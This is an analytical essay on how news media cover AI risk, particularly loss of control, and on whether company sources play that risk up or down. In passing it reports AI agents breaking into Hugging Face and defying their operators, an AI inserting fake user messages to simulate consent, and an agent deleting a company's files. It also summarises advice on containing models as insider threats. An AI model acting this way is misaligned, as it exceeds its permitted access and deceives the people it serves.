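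The existential group only roughly measures coverage of loss of control. It includes AI that works against human interests, but a warning about losing control of the financial system was classified under societal risks. One of the six groups that the researchers left out, "system and operational risks", was the third largest, with 14 percent of all summaries. It covers unsafe autonomous operation and malfunctions that endanger people, so a story about an AI agent that ignored its instructions and deleted a company's files would probably have gone there. Coverage of loss of control could therefore exceed seven percent.

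Coverage looks similar across regions. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry may influence coverage everywhere, or that newsrooms everywhere may have similar ideas about what counts as news. Only the first explanation would support the company-source hypothesis, and the counts fit both. The environmental figure is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the hypothesis, because energy use and carbon emissions are near-term harms but got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk.

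### News compared with academic papers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Across the six countries combined, 36 percent of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 33 percent covered misuse by malicious actors. Discrimination and toxic content followed at 20 percent, AI system safety and misinformation at 19 percent each, privacy and security at 15 percent, and human-computer interaction at 9 percent.

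The Repository also records how many of its academic papers mention each domain. Misuse ranks third, at 71 percent of the papers, and misinformation ranks last, at 46 percent. These percentages are much higher than the news figures because a paper that classifies risks tries to list them all, while a news story usually covers one or two, so only the rankings are comparable. Misuse ranks one place higher in the news than in the papers, and misinformation two places higher. Allaham and colleagues conclude that researchers often concentrate on technical failures while reporters prefer harms that people can see. A difference in that direction is plausible, but one or two places out of seven is modest.

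The domain called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers more than loss of control. It includes AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, AI that is unreliable, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI systems deserve rights. Its share of articles ranged from 14 percent in Australia to 21 percent in Israel, and there is no way to tell how much of that was about AI escaping control.

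The examples from American outlets show that stories under the same label can raise very different concerns. In this domain, left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards, such as ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind. Under the discrimination label, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, and left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

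In the 27-country study, too, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand was 23.1 percent, but the published percentages fit a sample of just 13 articles, three of them about existential risk.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The press raised concerns about losing control of AI before ChatGPT existed. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found that this concern grew over 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the press covered AI far more and with more alarm, though often without naming a specific risk.

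Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage on 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their sample grew from 132 articles a month to 842. They used software to label each sentence that mentioned AI by the type of situation it described, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

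Two annotators then read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch (35 percent by one annotator's count, 31 percent by the other's) and about two thirds of those from after it (64 and 67.5 percent). Part of the rise came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other. Ryazanov and colleagues noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what these were.

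A sentence such as "experts have warned about the dangers of AI" supports neither side of the argument over company sources. It makes AI sound dangerous without directing readers to bias or runaway systems, so they have to imagine the danger themselves. Such vague warnings also make risks harder to count. In the 27-country study, the researchers judged 97 of the hand-sorted summaries too general to describe any risk, but GPT-4o labelled only about five of these that way. It put the others into named categories, so some of the articles it counted under existential risk may have been this vague.

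Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest, "impending danger", accounted for 37 percent, while 13 percent were about useful or otherwise positive applications. The danger theme was most common in the *Daily Star* (50 percent) and *The Times* (47 percent) and least common in the *Daily Mail* (29 percent), with no clear pattern by political leaning.

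This 37 percent includes more than warnings of extinction. Roe and Perkins's danger theme covers Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" but also a headline about AI threatening a quarter of jobs, which is a near-term harm. The sample ended on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so it missed nearly all the headlines that followed.

After ChatGPT's release, Swedish opinion pieces about both short-term and long-term AI risks became more common, but those about short-term risks increased faster. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces about AI published in leading newspapers up to October 2023, and counted a risk only if it was central to the argument. Of the 74 pieces, 31 were about short-term risks, 11 were about long-term or existential risks, and 32 were not about risk. Academics wrote eight of the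 11 long-term pieces, and a single mathematician wrote four of those. People from companies wrote 15 pieces, one of them about long-term risks, but these numbers are too small to say much about company influence.

An article can also evoke existential fear through a comparison, such as the one with nuclear weapons that recurs in the three newspapers in the University of Manchester summary. For example, an article on export controls for computer chips might call AI the new atom bomb without naming any risk. A reader could well remember the bomb, but a count of articles about existential risk would probably not include this one.

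### Share and prominence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied media coverage of technology for two decades, argues that the press has made extinction the most prominent AI risk. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she writes that after ChatGPT's launch the media was "flooded with doomsday scenarios", and that other framings of AI got too little attention. She traces the warnings to the overlapping movements of rationality, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. She says reporters rarely mention these movements or the billionaires who fund them. On her account, the hidden influence is on the opposite side from the one the company-source hypothesis proposes.

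Her claim seems to contradict the 7 percent figure, but her evidence is mostly about how prominent the stories were. She cites the *TIME* cover of June 2023, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I picked out. She also cites an essay on "God-like AI" that was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. A *Guardian* journalist she cites said an article on AI's worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. The broadcaster John Humphrys, in a column for the polling company YouGov, listed front-page headlines from one week that spring. The *Daily Mail* had "AI could wipe out humanity", and *The Times* and *The Guardian* also led with extinction.

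A rare subject can still take up much of what people read. If a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI risks, seven of them about extinction, and each of those seven gets five times as many readers as each of the others, extinction accounts for 35 of every 128 readings, or 27 percent. The *Guardian* ratio is based on only two articles, so the real multiple could be much smaller, but any multiple above one would make extinction's share of reading larger than its share of articles.

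Timing also helps explain the disagreement. The 27-country study gives one average for 34 months, which would hide a burst of extinction stories in May and June 2023. Weiss-Blatt herself writes that the mood later shifted from threat to opportunity, and that people who used to warn of extinction now talk about national security.

Both accounts can be right, because extinction was a small part of AI risk coverage but was on magazine covers and front pages for some weeks in 2023. Her stronger claim, that the public was mainly getting "the science-fiction version", remains doubtful because most articles about AI's risks covered jobs, deception, privacy and bias. Researchers could test the claim by coding front pages and lead images separately from the articles, or by splitting Roe and Perkins's 248 danger headlines into those about jobs and those about annihilation.

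### What to compare the share with

The hypothesis holds only if loss of control got less coverage than it would have if reporters had quoted other people. A 7 percent share isn't enough to establish this. Whether that share looks low depends on how much coverage one thinks the subject should have had.

Expert opinion is the most obvious benchmark, but it is hard to translate into how much coverage each risk should get. Suppose experts agreed that AI had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone this century. An editor who allocated space by likelihood would run far more stories on fraud, which happens every day, than on extinction. An editor who multiplied likelihood by deaths would get 160 million expected deaths from a population of eight billion, and might put extinction on the front page every week. Experts also disagree. Prominent computer scientists signed the extinction statement, while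 none of the computer scientists in the Swedish sample wrote about long-term risk.

The academic literature is easier to count, and the comparison with the MIT Repository suggests that the press leans mildly toward visible harms. But a catalogue of risks doesn't show how much each one matters to the people who compiled it. Companies may also influence what scientists study, as the ties among Quebec's AI researchers suggest, so even news that matched the literature perfectly could reflect company influence.

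Measured against documented incidents, even 7 percent looks like too much press attention to extinction, because AI has never caused one. This benchmark will always favour harms that have already happened. It is also partly circular, because many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, come from newspaper articles. A harm that reporters ignore is less likely to enter the database, and its absence then seems to justify ignoring it.

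Incidents are a better benchmark for loss of control, which can happen on a small scale and without deaths. The news counts described here stop in October 2024 or earlier, well before OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coverage of loss of control has probably grown since then, because reporters had a real event to write about. Nobody's survival was at stake, so the 27-country scheme would probably file the break-in under crime or security, while the MIT scheme could file it under system safety. A researcher who repeated the 27-country count on this year's news might therefore find existential risk still near 7 percent, even if there were many more stories about AI agents defying their operators.

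## Whether company voices play loss of control up or down

The researchers who counted sources in AI news did not report what company sources said about loss of control. The executives' statements that made headlines show how widely company opinion ranges, but not how often newspaper readers see each view.

### Executives who play it down

Companies have a reason to sound reassuring, since public fear can reduce sales and lead to regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy executives typically played down risks. Some AI executives have done the same.

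IBM's leaders played down loss of control in 2017. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, chief executive Ginni Rometty assured business and political leaders that AI would not bring a robot takeover (Zillman, 2017, *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*). In June David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI business, wrote an open letter to Congress complaining about people who foresaw "massive job loss, or even an eventual AI 'overlord' that controls humanity" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress* and Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*). He called such talk "fear-mongering" and wrote that the real disaster would be to abandon or inhibit the technology too soon.

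Writing to lawmakers, Kenny dismissed loss of control outright. He dismissed mass unemployment in the same sentence, and he also argued against taxing automation. The risk he accepted was that people might not understand how a system had reached a decision. A newspaper that relied on him would have said less about runaway AI, but also less about the near-term harm of job loss.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gizmodo that IBM had staked the company on AI and feared government interference. He compared Kenny's approach to hiding the risk of a nuclear meltdown to avoid bad publicity, and noted that Chernobyl was much worse publicity. Gizmodo also quoted Francesca Rossi, a professor at the University of Padova, who applauded the letter. The article didn't mention that she also worked for IBM's research division and so had a stake in the subject.

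IBM's message had changed little by May 2023, when Montgomery (2023), its chief privacy officer, told a Senate committee that "AI is just a tool". She compared it to a wrench, which the law regulates according to what people build with it. Her comparison assumes that a person decides what the tool does, which is not true in a loss of control. BSA, a trade association whose members included IBM, Microsoft and Apple, told another Senate committee that its members' products did not resemble the sinister robots in films.

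Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training AI. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called both the idea that AI would end humanity and the forecast that it would destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He wanted policymakers to stop listening to "science fiction". Like Kenny, he played down a near-term harm and an extreme one together.

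The hypothesis fits two other executives better. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who was reported in 2024 as saying that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubting the more futuristic predictions. They also cite Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticised the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit for focusing on doomsday scenarios over "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Timnit Gebru, one of the industry's best-known critics, was giving reporters nearly the same advice. Clegg's remarks would steer a story toward near-term harms, as the hypothesis predicts, and readers might well take them for criticism of the industry.

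Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different argument in September 2026. He said that people won't use agents that disobey them, so companies have a "strong natural incentive" to build obedient ones (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). This treats loss of control as a product defect that will drive customers away. The argument is strongest when an agent harms its own user. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed another company, which had never chosen to use them.

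Companies can also keep loss of control out of the news by limiting what employees may say. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. A reporter who asked about the danger would have heard a warning from Altman but might not have heard an employee's specific worry.

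### Executives who warn, and the critics who distrust them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has issued the most detailed warnings. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gave reporters an advance copy of a 38-page essay that warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation. This was an information subsidy in Oscar Gandy's sense, meaning ready-made material for reporters, except that the material was about catastrophe. In July the company ran a commercial that implied AI could kill everyone, according to Landymore's *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (2026).

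Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. He named loss of control first among the risks, and wrote that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman agreed the industry should slow down and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial, listed people at Google DeepMind among those who joined the call. Reporters who relied on company sources that week would have written a great deal about loss of control.

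Critics see such warnings as good for business. Kayser-Bril (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the boldest version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, which compares AI with tobacco. He argues that cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives respond by pointing to enormous future harms. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and let executives claim that only they could control what they had built.

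Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European government documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised voluntary rules for AI companies seconds later. He says she then pushed to weaken the AI Act. But ChatGPT had appeared by then, and companies had ordinary complaints about the cost of the Act, so the same events could have happened without the warnings. He doubts that executives planned the strategy in secret, and thinks they probably noticed that the story worked.

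Emily Bender, who dismissed the extinction statement as a distraction, made that argument at book length with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025). Others argue that such warnings help to sell AI. When the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who thought Altman had a commercial reason to spread alarm and had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI helped to market it. The media scholar Serazio makes a similar point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026): "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepts that the danger may be real, and argues that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product.

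Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, and Huang made a similar accusation without naming a company. Critics can also point out that Altman talked of leaving the European market over proposed transparency rules shortly before he signed the extinction statement, as the technology writer Robert Bateman noted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. That makes the company look less sincere, but it also counts against the capture theory, because the bill was about extreme risks.

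### Statements by firm, date and audience

| Firm | Date | Speaker | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 2017 | Rometty | Business and political leaders | No robot takeover |
| IBM | June 2017 | Kenny | Congress | Fear of an AI "overlord" is unfounded |
| IBM | May 2023 | Montgomery | Senate | AI is a tool; regulate its uses |
| Meta | 2024 | Clegg | Press | Concentrate on present problems |
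| Meta | September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Public | The market will keep AI safe |
| Nvidia | July 2026 | Huang | Press and policymakers | The end of humanity is "nonsense" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2023 | Hassabis | Public | Extinction is a global priority |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Altman | Public | Extinction is a global priority |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Altman | Public | Slow down |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Amodei | Press, then public | Civilisation is in danger |
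| Anthropic | July 2026 | Commercial | Consumers | AI could kill everyone |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Amodei | Public and governments | Loss of control is a risk; slow down |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Scott | Public | Extinction is a global priority |
| Microsoft | October 2026 | Nadella | Businesses | Contain models as possible insider threats |

In this small sample, a speaker's firm predicts the message better than the date or the audience. IBM's executives reassured politicians in both 2017 and 2023, while Anthropic has warned consumers, reporters and governments. But individuals do change their minds. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice a dangerous AI and switch it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

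It is hard to say whether Microsoft plays loss of control up or down. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, according to IT Brew (2023). *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, by Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), discusses control without mentioning extinction. Nadella advised companies to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, to keep its permissions and activity logs out of its reach, and to make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. This advice also suits Microsoft, which sells security software and offers its customers models from several developers.

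The table has no row for investors, the audience that matters most to the theory that danger sells. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, a conventional pitch. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (March 2026) reported that the image of immensely powerful AI helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. Only 26 percent of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. Anthropic put the frightening message in a commercial, though a company that wanted only to sell would have good reason to send it to investors and keep it from everyone else.

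Although the industry is divided, readers don't necessarily hear both sides equally. Musk, Altman and Amodei dominate the coverage, as the media-monitoring figures for 2026 showed. If reporters quote seven reassuring executives ten times each and three alarmed ones a hundred times each, 81 percent of the quotations play the risk up, even though most of the executives play it down.

### The Distraction Argument

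Critics usually make the case about distraction in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it as a formal argument from sources that include a 2023 *Nature* editorial:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI
   - (a) increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
   - (c) lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and
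   - (d) leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes now.

The premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with present harms, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

All four parts of the first premise are empirical, and each claims both that something is happening and that talk of existential risk causes it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction warnings caused this. They suggest that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry.

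On (b), they accept that executives are prominent but think this reflects executives' money and power, which let them dominate policy debates in many fields. The events of September 2026 also count against the claim about self-regulation. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's policy chief asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models, whereas Zuckerberg, who opposed the slowdown, wanted to leave safety to each company.

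The evidence that company voices play up loss of control is mixed, because executives also talk about present harms when their brands are at stake. In 2024, Google's chief executive called the Gemini image generator's biased pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Meta's Nick Clegg wanted the debate to move away from future risks altogether.

Against (d), Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples are American and date from 2023 and 2024, so they aren't evidence against Kayser-Bril's account of Europe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, and they also think the idea has drawn policymakers toward speculative threats. They, too, cite von der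 Leyen's speech and SB 1047, but the bill was vetoed, so it is weak evidence that the idea influenced the law.

The second premise depends on whether attention is zero-sum, so that more for one risk means less for another. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, thinks it is. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he wrote that time regulators spend on keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons is time they don't spend on data privacy or antitrust. Swoboda and colleagues reply that warnings about extreme risks can strengthen the case for regulating AI in general, but they concede that there may be some trade-offs, and therefore some distraction. Survey experiments can show whether individual readers swap one worry for another, but the results may not apply to a parliament, which has a fixed number of sitting days.

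Swoboda and colleagues' version also requires critics to prove more than they need to. Evidence that legislators had dropped a bill on biased software to make room for one on extinction would make a good case by itself, even if investment and executives' influence had never changed. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the defence, too, comes partly from an interested party.

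### Motive and independent evidence

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If it did, we would have to reject Huang's reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings, since Nvidia would presumably sell fewer chips if companies slowed down.

Many people independent of the AI companies also take catastrophic AI risk seriously. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. The second outcome is close to loss of control, which most polls leave out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to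 sign a promise not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk.

Academics are not always independent of companies, as the Quebec researchers with company ties showed, and Hinton had worked at Google for years. The survey supports the general warning but not Amodei's timetable of 6 to 12 months, and nearly half of the respondents put the risk below 10 percent. Even so, the warning doesn't depend on company voices, and a sales motive doesn't easily explain why some people gave up money to make it.

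Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that he invented the fear to raise money. But it doesn't refute Serazio's claim that the warnings serve as a sales pitch whether or not the speakers intend it.

The hypothesis about news coverage, though, depends on how often company people warn of the danger, how often they dismiss it, and what other sources would have said in their place. Their sincerity doesn't matter here, because an insincere warning takes up as much of an article as a sincere one.

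### Counting company quotations by risk

To tell whether company voices play loss of control up or down, a researcher would have to record whether each speaker warns about the risk or dismisses it, as well as who speaks and which risks come up. Suppose company people supply 400 of 1,000 quotations about AI risk, and 50 of the 100 about loss of control. By mentions alone, they seem to play the risk up, since they supply half of the quotations about it but only 40 percent of all quotations. But if 30 of their 50 quotations dismiss the danger, compared with 5 of the 50 from everyone else, then they supply only 20 of the 65 warnings, or 31 percent, and are playing the risk down.

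The researcher would also need to report the results by firm and by year, because averaging Nvidia with Anthropic would hide the differences between them. If warnings became more common before share sales but not after accidents, that would support the marketing theory. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good place to start, because many newsrooms covered it.

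## What the "not the Terminator" disclaimer does

People on both sides of the debate about loss of control say that AI is not like *The Terminator*, so the remark is hard to classify as a warning or a dismissal. Some speakers fear loss of control and want listeners to take them seriously. Others think the fear is misplaced and would rather talk about present harms, or they are selling something and want to reassure customers. The hypothesis assumes that the remark lowers concern, which is the opposite of what the worried speakers intend.

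### Who makes the remark, and why

Advocates of work on AI risk first complained about the Terminator pictures in news articles. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". She disliked the picture because it suggests malice, which real AI systems don't have. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, told the podcaster Sam Harris that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator in every article. He said nobody sensible expects computer chips to spontaneously want to hurt people.

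In 2022, a pseudonymous writer, skluug, quoted that interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, along with one from March 2021 in which the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed AI risk on the podcast *The Weeds*. Her host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator," she said. She thought films about robots that hate humanity had damaged the field, because anyone who pictures robots with guns will find the whole subject ridiculous.

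Kelsey Piper considers the film a bad picture of a real danger, but Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, treated the danger itself as science fiction. They wrote that Geoffrey Hinton's recent warning about large language models conjured up science-fiction blockbusters. They urged readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on the problems of today.

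US Vice President JD Vance made the most prominent recent remark of this kind in September 2026, after a White House meeting with technology executives. He said that many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, the military computer network in the Terminator films, but that terminators coming to "take over our nuclear weapons" was "just not gonna happen" (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). He named hacking as the most obvious danger so far, told developers to take responsibility for products that hurt people, and warned against a "massive new regulatory regime".

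Vance talked about a near-term harm instead of loss of control, as the hypothesis predicts, but he is an elected official, not a company source. Under Bennett's indexing idea, reporters would have carried his remark whatever the companies thought of it. However, he had just met with the companies, so they may have influenced what he said.

Company employees have offered similar reassurance. In a BBC article that contrasted a new *Terminator* film with real AI, Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "The reality is, that's not going to happen." Yglesias quoted him in *The case for Terminator analogies*, a 2022 Slow Boring newsletter.

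One example addressed to buyers is Phil Kurz's 2023 column in the trade magazine *TV Tech*. Kurz described the film's robots crushing skulls, acknowledged that the signatories of the extinction statement might be right, and then told broadcasters that AI was already improving their captions and video compression. He said the perils they faced were "not apocalyptic in nature". Kurz is a journalist and doesn't sell AI, but his readers buy broadcasting equipment.

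Companies can also give this reassurance without mentioning the Terminator. *Let AI go 'a little bit rogue,' says SharkNinja CIO* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a PepsiCo executive who said of AI at an October 2026 conference, "For sure, it won't kill us." Shibani Ahuja of Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, said that recent stories were about tests in which models went "rogue by design". Her explanation doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which was a real attack on a company.

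That break-in also reversed the meaning of the comparison. Fortune's *James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026) reported that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for the break-in, so people were now using the film to say that the warnings had been right.

Some writers use the film in the same article both to dismiss fears about AI and to express them. Steven Greenhut's column against AI regulation, R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), has the disclaimer as its headline. Further down, Greenhut cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which documented 1,664 "loss of control incidents" in 2026. In one, an AI system inserted fake messages from its user into a conversation to simulate consent. He writes that the report reads like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware. Someone who saw only the headline would not know that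 the report alarmed him.

The disclaimer is ambiguous largely because the films combine an android with a shotgun, time travel, and a defence computer that resists being switched off and starts a nuclear war. A speaker who says "this is not the Terminator" leaves listeners to guess which part she means. Kelsey Piper rejected the hatred and the guns but still worried about extinction, while Vance rejected the takeover itself. Readers can't see that difference if a reporter shortens either answer to "experts say this is not the Terminator".

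### Ten quotations from the Science Media Centre

The Science Media Centre is a British press office that collects scientists' comments on the news and supplies them to journalists, which makes it an information subsidy for science. Its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* gave reporters comments from ten academics on the May 2023 extinction statement, all on a single web page. The table sorts the academics by whether they mentioned a film, whether they called the warning a distraction and whether they took the risk of extinction seriously.

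| Academic | Film mentioned | Calls it a distraction | Takes the risk seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noel Sharkey, Sheffield | None | Yes | No |
| Martyn Thomas, Gresham College | None | No | Yes |
| Nello Cristianini, Bath | None | No | Unclear; wants a specific scenario |
| Maria Liakata, Queen Mary | *2001*, *Wall-E* | No | Yes, but puts present harms first |
| Mhairi Aitken, Alan Turing Institute | Hollywood blockbusters | Yes | No |
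| Tony Cohn, Leeds | None | No | Yes, for future systems |
| Andrew Rogoyski, Surrey | *The Terminator* | No | Yes, mainly through economic shock |
| Oscar Mendez Maldonado, Surrey | *The Terminator* | No | Partly, as misuse by people |
| Carissa Veliz, Oxford | None | Yes | Thinks lesser harms much likelier |
| Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | None | No | No; blames careless or malicious users |

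Four of the ten mentioned films and three called the warning a distraction, but only Aitken did both. Two of the four who mentioned films, Liakata and Rogoyski, took the risk seriously, as did two of the six who didn't mention films. Some of these judgments are debatable, and ten people are too few for a meaningful percentage, but mentioning a film was a poor guide to whether the speaker dismissed the danger.

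Rogoyski thought the threat could be real, and wrote that a malicious AI could wreck fragile economies, which would be "much simpler than the Terminator/Skynet Armageddon". He was using the film to make the danger more believable. Liakata wrote that extinction risk should be discussed and reduced, but that the most severe and immediate risks didn't come from an AI turning on people as the computer HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She then used the film *Wall-E* to illustrate her fear that people who rely on AI will stop thinking for themselves.

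Mendez Maldonado objected to the headlines because, he wrote, the words "AI could cause extinction" bring to mind a Terminator-style takeover, while the document was much more about what people might do to each other with AI. The statement mentions no scenario, which Cristianini complained about, so Mendez Maldonado was presumably describing the list of eight risks on the Center for AI Safety's website. According to Kurz, that list also includes deception and "proxy gaming", in which a system pursues a flawed measure of what people want. Mendez Maldonado's disclaimer therefore left out loss of control, which the warning had included.

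Nearly all the academics steered readers toward near-term harms. Sharkey wrote about biased software in policing and job interviews, Cohn about fake news, Rogoyski about jobs, and Veliz about the erosion of democracy. The hypothesis predicts this pattern but attributes it to company sources.

None of the ten works for an AI company. All but Thomas and Veliz answered the Centre's request to declare their interests, and four declared none. Cristianini had written a book about why intelligent machines don't think like people, Mendez Maldonado had public funding for farm robotics, and Cohn was on secondment to the Alan Turing Institute to test the reasoning of large models. Schroeder de Witt, who said the safety debate pays too little attention to cybersecurity, was building an alliance between cybersecurity and AI safety researchers, which is an interest but hardly a commercial one. Several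 of the ten were openly suspicious of the companies. Aitken thought big technology firms were using the extinction story to divert attention from their own decisions, and Thomas warned of "anti-competitive special pleading".

The comments that dismissed the risk were also the easiest for a reporter to quote. Sharkey and Veliz each wrote fewer than 100 words and included a quotable line, while Thomas and Cohn, who took the risk seriously, each wrote several hundred words with qualifications. A reporter on deadline would probably quote Sharkey, and the story would then include an independent professor's dismissal of the risk even though no company was involved.

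Two of the arguments on the page are also less accurate after the Hugging Face break-in than they were in 2023. Aitken described AI systems as programs that "do what they are programmed to do", and Cohn thought that humans setting the goals was a strong safeguard.

### The pictures and the stories that experts complain about

Javorsky and Yudkowsky were responding to pictures, and researchers have counted such pictures in German news. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) examined 818 images from 589 articles with AI in the headline or subtitle. The articles appeared in six national quality newspapers and magazines, either in 2019 or in the year from November 2022. Three coders recorded the objects in each image, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.74.

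People were the most common subject in both periods, making up 44 and 45 percent of everything pictured. They were usually the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16 to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 percent. After ChatGPT's release, robots made up only 8 percent of the objects pictured in articles on generative AI. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists may have stopped imagining AI as a humanlike machine once they could use a chatbot themselves.

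Although robots made up a smaller share of the objects in the later images, their number nearly doubled, from about 35 in 2019 (16 percent of 219 objects) to 67. Over the same period, the number of images in these papers more than quadrupled. The robots also became more alike, with 97 percent of them humanoid, up from 80 percent.

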